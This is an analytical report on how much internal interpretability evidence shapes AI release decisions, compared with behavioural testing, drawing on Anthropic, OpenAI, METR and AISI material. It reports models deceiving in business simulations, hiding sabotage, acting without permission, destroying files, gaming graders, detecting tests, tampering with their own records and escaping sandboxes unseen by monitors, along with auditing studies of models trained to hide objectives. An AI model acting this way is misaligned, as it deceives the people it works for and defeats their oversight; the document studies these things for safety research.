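The engineers could also have tested the explanation without looking inside the model, by giving it a calculation too hard to do before calling the tool. It would then have no answer of its own. If it copied out the rigged result faithfully, the explanation would look right. This experiment is easy to run, but someone has to think of the explanation first, and here it came from the graph.

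Anthropic went on to release the model, but it describes no decision that depended on the graph. The case does show how internal evidence can overturn an interpretation of a model's behaviour.

### What the releases turned on

Anthropic's rules at the time gave this kind of evidence little role in release decisions. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company assigned each model an AI Safety Level based on what the model was able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. That level determined the safeguards the model needed. Suppression tests and attribution graphs mostly provide evidence about what a model is inclined to do.

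Anthropic ran automated tests of Sonnet 4.5's abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous research, and compared the results with earlier models' results. Sonnet 4.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on many of the tests, so Anthropic gave it the same level of protection, level 3. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed level 3, though it hadn't established that it did. The interpretability work was new, and Anthropic listed it among the tests that informed the release, but its stated reasons for the safety level all concerned the model's capabilities.

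The procedure for Opus 4.6 was more elaborate. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate stress-testing team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. The hardest question was whether the model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, which would have called for stronger safeguards. Benchmarks no longer settled this, because the model's scores had roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set in advance. Instead, it relied mainly on people's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job.

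When Anthropic's tests could no longer show whether a model could replace a researcher, the company asked its staff. No internal measurement could have answered the question, since nobody knows which features a model would need for that work.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at concealing sabotage and more inclined to take actions on a computer without permission. It added that none of the increases in misbehaviour "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". That statement covers only the increases, so reassuring findings may still have supported the decision to release the model. Alarming internal evidence might also have delayed the release. On the published record, though, the internal evidence agreed with the behavioural tests, so it is best graded as corroborating.

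Anthropic did withhold one model, Mythos Preview. In early 2026, the model showed it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic says it withheld the model largely because of these skills, and that its scaling policy did not require it to do so.

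By essentially every measure Anthropic had, Mythos Preview was the best-behaved model it had trained, which favoured release. Anthropic found features linked to rule-breaking inside the model during reckless actions, but it doesn't cite them as a reason for withholding the model. Because people learned of the model's hacking skills by watching it hack, the decisive evidence in the year's most prominent case of a withheld model was behavioural.

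### One day to review a model

Testing a model before its public release does not protect the company's own computers if employees are already using it. Early results from the training of Mythos Preview suggested that it would be very capable, which worried Anthropic enough to introduce a new kind of review. Before making an early version widely available to staff, it set aside 24 hours to assess internally whether the model was likely to cause damage. The model passed, and employees got access on 24 February.

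After the rollout, employees ran into the reckless behaviour that later led Anthropic to change the training, so the review had either missed it or found too little of it to stop the rollout. Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the model's development. It didn't think these errors made Mythos Preview dangerous, but it wrote that the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models.

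A one-day review is likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something destructive in one task out of 10,000, and the reviewers can get through 2,000 tasks in a day. The chance that they see no destructive action is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. A few hundred employees who each give the model dozens of tasks a day would probably see one within a few days.

Internal evidence could in principle improve the odds of catching a rare behaviour, if a warning sign inside the model is more common than the behaviour. OpenAI's toxic persona feature may be such a sign. The features for rule-breaking in Mythos Preview would have been less useful for catching its reckless actions. Turning them up sometimes made the model more cautious, so a reviewer who saw them active in an ordinary transcript wouldn't have known whether to expect recklessness or caution.

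Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review process before internal deployment, so the early review specially arranged for one model seems to have become routine.

### How much weight the risk reports give to internal evidence

Since early 2026, Anthropic has published its overall case for the safety of its models in separate risk reports, which show more clearly how it weighs different kinds of evidence. The update for Mythos Preview put the risk from misalignment at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Misalignment here means a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who built or use it.

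Much of that argument rests on experience with earlier models. Anthropic reasons that those models couldn't have hidden harmful goals across a very large number of uses, so somebody would have noticed if they had any, and that a model trained in much the same way probably doesn't have them either. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in ability than previous releases. It said it was also reassured by the "limited amount" of interpretability work it had done on recent models.

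The August report makes eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately training bad ones, an examination of how Anthropic trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Internal evidence probably enters mainly through the assessment, alongside a good deal of behavioural testing. One listed limitation is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This is one of the few points in the argument where better evidence from inside the models would help directly.

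Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" in that report, according to a summary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for one category of chemical and biological risk also worsened, after the company disclosed that a safety classifier had an unnoticed gap in its coverage for eleven months. This gap had a more visible effect on the ratings than any published finding from inside a model.

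In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the report on Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places. METR was harsher in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

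Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't repeat suppression tests or examine activations. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

If METR is right, the releases of 2026 were safe largely because the models weren't able to cause a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, the company has to show that the model won't, and it would then have to rely much more on evidence from inside the model than companies have so far.

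### Behavioural evidence is getting weaker

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published by AISI in December 2026, has figures that bear on how soon that might happen. It tracks how easily a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable. These monitors are usually language models that read another model's actions, its written reasoning or both. The researchers found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected.

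One such property is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model that can solve 40-minute problems without writing anything down could perhaps also plan a small act of sabotage that way.

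Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it without them.

In another experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version of Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed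 the most complicated series of actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. For a company deciding on a release, a clean set of transcripts is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago. A model that reasons without writing still has to compute something, which a probe or an NLA might detect. But AISI's experiments only compared models with each other, so they don't show whether activations are better evidence than text.

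Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans partly because of this trend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published the day after AISI's report, explains that the team used to aim mainly at a complete understanding of how networks work. It now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations to catch misbehaviour a model doesn't put into words. The team has also put a lot of work into investigating incidents, including the attack during AISI's test, often to find out what the model took the situation to be. None of this work is about approving a release, and for now Anthropic seems to find internal evidence most useful during training and after something has gone wrong.

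### OpenAI and Google

The other leading developers have published less about internal evidence in their release decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may adapt their answers. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists four ways the company checks its models: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, and automated agents that search for misbehaviour. All four can work from text alone, though an agent could also use interpretability tools.

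OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. Its agents had tried to tamper with their own records and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, the models' reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had succeeded in altering its recorded reasoning. OpenAI also observed that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored. Google DeepMind likewise reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions. In one test, Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

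Both companies found these problems in text, and both released the models. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI or Google delaying or cancelling a release because of something in a model's activations. Both have the expertise, since Google uses probes to protect Gemini from misuse and OpenAI found the toxic persona feature in one of its own commercial models. Perhaps they don't publish how they weigh such evidence, but Anthropic, which publishes the most about it, hasn't reported a release decision that depended on it either.

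## The case that watching behaviour is enough

Companies have made some of their biggest corrections to AI models after just watching what the models did. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days and later traced a strange verbal habit to a training reward. Anthropic removed one kind of training from its Claude models and added another. If most faults are like these, engineers could manage with good tests, attentive users and careful records.

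### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, and it completed the release on Friday. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

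OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company had run standard test sets and safety evaluations, let expert testers talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The test results looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. None of its release tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

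OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI doesn't mention using activations to diagnose or fix the problem. It promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to block a launch over a personality problem even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

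Looking inside the model might not have helped. A persona vector for flattery is useful only to someone who has decided to check for flattery, and that person could have written an ordinary test instead. But relying on users to find the fault exposed a great many of them to it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### What Anthropic removed and what it added

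Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. Several Claude models, including Opus 4.7, lied about paying refunds, fixed prices with competitors or used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices.

Anthropic found that training meant to teach Opus 4.7 business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to the model's dishonesty. The company left this training out of Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the new model still fixed prices, though less often, and the testers found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour.

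Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted prices about twice as high from honest ones. The missing training may not explain all of this, because Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7, when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. At the highest setting it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to condense its memory of earlier events more often.

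Dropping the training on hostile agents may also have had drawbacks outside the simulation. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi suspects that dropping the training was responsible.

The improvement in honesty didn't carry over to later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model, released in June, a step back towards the earlier behaviour. In August, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Removing a whole block of training is a crude fix, and Anthropic said at the time that it was still looking for a way to teach business skills without also teaching dishonesty.

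This case doesn't fully support the sceptic. Anthropic says only that it monitors and investigates how training environments affect its models, which could involve transcripts, activations or both. It doesn't say when it found the cause, or which of Opus 4.7's tests had missed the dishonesty. Its earlier system cards had described bad behaviour in Vending-Bench, so some of the symptoms were already known.

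The order of events is clearer for Mythos Preview. Employees got an early version on February 24, 2026, and it proved reckless. Anthropic added training environments in response and described them in a report on April 7, so the repair took at most six weeks. The environments penalise the model for four kinds of behaviour: giving itself extra permissions, destroying things while cleaning up, destroying things to get around an obstacle, and doing far more than the user asked.

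The tests before February 24 had not prepared Anthropic for the most worrying behaviour, which it reports came from complex internal use and not from its evaluation suite. Anthropic had also checked the training environments for exploitable flaws beforehand and fixed many, but some remained.

The new environments reward the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for completing the task, since rewarding completion might teach it to do the same things more discreetly. Anthropic also made them unlike both its evaluations and the situations in which employees had seen the problem, so any improvement in either of those would mean that the training had generalised. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved versions that predated its most effective training changes. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the policy institute IST, notes that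 Anthropic called the final model greatly improved but didn't claim that the reckless behaviour had gone.

### A habit of mentioning goblins

OpenAI took longer to fix an odd verbal habit in ChatGPT. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and the habit got worse over the following months.

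OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff and users noticed more mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The researchers next compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. That explained the goblins in the Nerdy personality, but users who hadn't chosen that personality were seeing them too. When the researchers tracked the habit through training, they found that it had grown by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's answers had also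 gone into later fine-tuning data, so each model could learn the habit from text that an earlier one had written. The researchers also found the habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after it first measured the problem. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it had the same habit, so the company added an instruction against the habit in Codex, its coding agent.

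No ordinary benchmark would have caught the goblins, because one goblin in an answer does no harm. People noticed them by reading answers, and the researchers found the cause by counting words. But the researchers also needed information beyond the model's inputs and outputs, including the scores that a reward had given to particular answers and the fine-tuning data. An outside tester with access only to ChatGPT could have linked the goblins to the Nerdy personality but not to the reward. The sceptic's position is more convincing if "watching behaviour" includes keeping training records, which developers have and outsiders usually don't.

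Text has been the main evidence after serious incidents too. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on the agents' transcripts and their messages to each other.

### Four arguments for doubt

The best-known arguments against relying on interpretability are older than most of these cases, and several come from interpretability researchers. Some critics doubt that the tools are useful and others doubt that a network can be understood, but few argue that watching behaviour is enough.

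Stephen Casper proposed an engineering standard in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A tool for studying networks is useful to engineers if it helps them find or fix faults better than the alternatives do.
2. Researchers have mostly tried their tools on toy problems or hand-picked examples, and have seldom compared them with other ways of doing the same job.
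3. The field therefore hasn't shown that its tools are useful to engineers.

The conclusion rests on a lack of evidence, so better evidence could overturn it. Casper recommended planting faults in networks and seeing which tools find them. Some work, including Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, has since met the standard, at least on cost. Rakuten's detector for personal data does less well by it, because an ordinary text classifier matched the detector.

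One could also object that the standard gives research too little time to prove useful. The researchers who discovered attention sinks didn't design a better language model than anyone else, but designers at OpenAI later drew on their work. Judging that work by its immediate usefulness would have undervalued it. This objection is easy to abuse, though, since any line of research might turn out to be useful one day.

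Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticised interpretability research more broadly in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). A theory of impact is an account of how research will lead to some benefit, such as catching a deceptive model before its release. Segerie argued that each theory people had proposed fails, either because the tools can't do what it requires or because something simpler can do it as well. If that is true of every theory, researchers who care about safety should mostly work on something else. Segerie thought, for example, that preventing deception was more workable than detecting it inside a finished model.

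Segerie's argument depends on the uses it lists, and a single use that survives both objections would disprove a claim about every use. Screening traffic with little compute seems to be one. The comparison with simpler methods can also change over time. Those methods are weaker when models can recognise a test or solve hard problems without writing anything down, and neither ability was much of a concern in 2023. Segerie's challenge is still worth applying to individual projects. In the repair of Claude's refusals of safety research, for instance, experiments with wording identified the trigger, and the features were only consistent with that finding.

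Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's objection, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), is to one kind of understanding. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour from its parts, as an engineer might explain a clock. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. The behaviour of a large network comes from interactions among an enormous number of parts, as it does in a brain or the weather.
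2. A system like that usually has no accurate explanation short enough for a person to follow.
3. Years of well-funded attempts have produced few explanations that hold up or that anyone can use.
4. Explaining large networks part by part is therefore a poor bet.

One of their examples is a Google DeepMind study of how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The study's explanation held only partly when the researchers changed the answer labels.

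Hendrycks and Hiscott still support looking inside models, but they prefer to study directions that represent whole concepts, and to read or steer those without explaining the parts beneath them. Probes and persona vectors work this way. Their argument also doesn't apply to most of the internal findings that changed a decision, such as the outliers that led to LLM.int8() and to Meta's registers, because those findings needed no full explanation.

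Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave the most specific warning in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025):

1. To clear a model of deception, one needs strong evidence that something is absent.
2. Current tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and researchers often can't tell whether their labels for the rest are right.
3. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to hide from the tools.
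4. A clean result from inside a model is therefore not reliable proof that it is honest.

Nothing published contradicts this. Anthropic's study of refusals, which relied partly on the absence of features for concealment, has the same weakness.

Nanda thinks that behavioural methods can't give this assurance either, and concludes that developers should use both behavioural and internal methods. If two detectors each miss 20% of deceptive answers and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. But if they always miss the same answers, the second adds nothing. The value of internal evidence therefore depends on whether its mistakes differ from those of behavioural methods. They did for Anthropic's jailbreak detectors, but nobody has a comparable result for a real model that was trying to deceive its developers.

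### The pragmatic reply

DeepMind's team mostly agreed with the critics. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives up near-complete reverse engineering as the main goal. The team says it will start from problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller, scored problems that stand in for the real ones.

This position accepts Casper's standard and most of Segerie's challenge, but not the claim that watching behaviour is enough. In the team's leading example, Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without needing a theory of how the network detects a test. A tester who used only prompts would have struggled to make the same measurement, because telling a model that a test scenario is real may make it more suspicious.

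The reply also makes the field easier to judge, because a team that uses proxy tasks can lose to a simpler method. Without such tests, a team that hopes to understand everything eventually can explain away any disappointing year. Anthropic's interpretability researchers moved in the same direction a year later. But proxy tasks help only if they resemble the real problem, and researchers have to invent examples of the deception they most want to catch.

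### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers still disagree even about what one neuron does. A neuron here is a unit in a layer that outputs one number. For years the standard view has been that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several unrelated ones. This view is the main reason researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, so a neuron that was positive for French text and negative for computer code would count as two units with one main job each, though someone looking at the whole neuron might call it a mixture. The following month, Anthropic's *Returning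 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

If Cammarata's claim holds for other models, it removes one reason to think that networks are unreadable. It does much less to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, whose argument depends on how the parts interact. A thousand clearly labelled neurons still form 499,500 pairs, and most behaviour involves far more than two neurons. A neuron with a "main job" could also have minor ones, which could matter in the rare situations that worry safety researchers.

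The dispute is better evidence for the sceptics because it shows how much remains unsettled. Researchers spent several years and a great deal of computing power on SAEs, partly because they believed that neurons were hopelessly mixed. If they are still arguing about that in late 2026, no company should base a release on a claim to understand its model. Engineers can, however, use a probe without settling the question.

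### What behaviour can leave out

Tests that a model can't recognise are hard to build. Opus 4.8 easily told even Anthropic's most realistic simulated audits apart from real coding sessions, which Anthropic calls concerning. Anthropic had more success when it continued real sessions in a sandbox, where nearly everything the model saw was genuine.

Anthropic was partly reassured by an experiment on the model's internals, in which suppressing its awareness of being tested changed its behaviour only modestly. The blogger thezvi thought the change was not small, but still concluded from the system card as a whole that, apart from questions about the model's welfare, people were not yet learning very much from looking inside.

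Models also do much of the grading. Opus 4.7 judged how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles, and two such similar models may miss the same problems. A LessWrong critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects to this and argues that the card is sometimes more reassuring than its evidence supports, though it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

The best behavioural answer to these problems is to watch the model in real use, where there is no test for it to recognise. Anthropic treats monitored use by its own staff as its main protection against misleading tests. But ordinary work rarely includes the extreme situations in which a model might do the most harm. The model can also do real damage during staff use, as happened when early versions of Mythos Preview destroyed files.

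Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully explain its answers, because the reasoning can leave out what caused them. Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of how it thinks. It makes the weaker claim that if a topic never comes up in the written reasoning, the model probably isn't working through a long chain of steps about it. Without writing down intermediate results, the model would have to fit every step into the calculation for a single token.

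Reading a model's written reasoning protects against complicated plans better than against simple acts. A model may not need to reason step by step to deliberately do a task slightly badly. Models can also do slightly better with filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, so some useful calculation is unrelated to the text they write.

Findings on Opus 4.8 give a rough measure of what a model's written output leaves out. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. According to thezvi, Anthropic's study of the model's internals found unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of cases, and in about 0.5% the model seemed to be exploiting it. The two studies may not have used the same sample or definitions, so the fivefold difference between 0.1% and 0.5% is only suggestive. The difference also depends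 on tools for reading the model's internals, whose false-alarm rate is hard to measure.

The hardest faults to catch are the ones nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and had little reason to create one for goblins. An SAE or a natural language autoencoder (NLA) might be better at catching such faults, because researchers can use it without first deciding what to look for.

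So far, though, the clearest test of this supports the sceptics. Anthropic monitored both transcripts and internal features while it trained Mythos Preview. It saw some reward hacking that resembled the model's later recklessness, but couldn't tell how this would carry over to real work. It hasn't said how much of the feature monitoring was in place before the first version reached its staff. It later wrote that when it gave them that version, "we were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed." Employees discovered the problem by using the model.

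## Experiments comparing internal and behavioural methods

Nobody knows whether examining Mythos Preview's activations more closely would have revealed its recklessness sooner, because Anthropic could train and release the model only once. In an experiment, researchers can repeat the search by planting a fault in a model, giving investigators different tools, and counting how many find the fault with each. The results help test the weak sceptical claim that internal evidence rarely changes a decision that behavioural evidence would not have changed anyway.

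### A game with a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of an auditing game, in which teams look for a model's fault without knowing what it is. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted a reward model (the grader in preference training) would score highly, even when this didn't help the user.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The first trained the model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate and rating advice lower if it suggests seeing a doctor. The second taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The researchers used the other five to check that the model had learned a general aim and not just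 47 separate behaviours.

Three of the four teams found the objective. All three had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result can't show how much looking inside the model helped. Anyone who searches the training data for "reward model" will find the fake Oxford study without examining any activations. With only four teams, the one failure would have fallen on the fourth team a quarter of the time even if access made no difference.

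Giving a team the weights but not the training data doesn't fully separate access to one from access to the other. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave some of them a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Those agents succeeded when the SAE had been trained on the same data as the faulty model, and failed when its training text left out the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first kind of SAE is just a complicated way to search the training data, because the texts people look up to interpret its features could include the Oxford study itself.

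### The same model without its training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE only on generic text. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. It could prompt the faulty model, and in different runs it also had the NLA, the SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these.

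Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA over the reply. The NLA's explanations described the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help agents with or without that access. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model.

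One result supports the sceptic. Agents that could search only the pre-training text did well without internal tools, and did better than agents that could search all the data. They searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the fake study almost immediately. Agents with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there. The NLA did not help agents that had only the pre-training text, and may have distracted them.

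The researchers also made some choices that helped the NLA. They trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the explanations often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The NLA also started as a copy of the faulty model, which had already been trained on the fake documents. A company could do the same with its own model, but some of the explanations may have come from the verbalizer's memory of those documents and not from the activation.

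An agent won only if it established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers had amended an earlier rubric that gave too little credit for internal evidence of this knowledge. An agent that correctly listed the model's odd habits but missed their common origin lost. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. Knowing the origin is still useful to a developer because it helps identify which documents to remove, whereas a developer with only a list of habits might patch each one separately.

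### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one faulty model might fail on another, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained models to have each behaviour using either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. Then they used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to disclose the behaviour.

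The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the faulty model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the behavioural tools bypass the usual chat format. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a plain passage with no conversation. The researchers tested each of the three alone and with a second language model that produces many varied inputs. The internal tools included SAEs, steering, and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about an activation).

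| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural. Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then trained not to confess by the weaker method. On these models, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued false leads.

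One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either prefilling or text completion plus a helper. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. Both methods of looking inside the model clearly beat chatting, but prefilling and text completion did at least as well without looking inside.

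The table also shows that, without a helper, the behavioural tools were no better than chatting. This was partly because the agent didn't use them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues put the internal tools through several rounds of filtering, but the SAE and the oracle read activations from only 50 generic prompts. One faulty model gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour, perhaps because generic prompts wouldn't trigger activations related to Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

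The benchmark also measures how well Haiku 4.5 uses a tool's output. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku 4.5 kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have connected those features to the cheating. The hardest models had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat chatting by more than 2.1 points, so the results there give little reason to prefer either approach.

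### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task. They trained one group of models to give hints about a secret word, another to follow a coded instruction in the prompt, and a third to give advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman. The models denied having this knowledge when asked. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it.

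One internal tool, the logit lens, turns the activation at a middle layer straight into predictions of the next word. Another used an SAE. Many features are active on almost any text, so the researchers ranked each feature f by

score(f) = ā · log(1/d)

where ā is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and d is the fraction of ordinary text on which it is active. Suppose a feature for punctuation has an average activation of 2 and is active on half of all tokens. Its score is 2 × 0.69 = 1.4. A feature for gold jewellery with an average of 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 6.9, so the auditor sees it first.

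When the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The internal tools did better than reading the replies alone but worse than these two methods. A good explanation, from Cywiński and colleagues, is that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The internal tools helped more clearly on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use the secret to answer.

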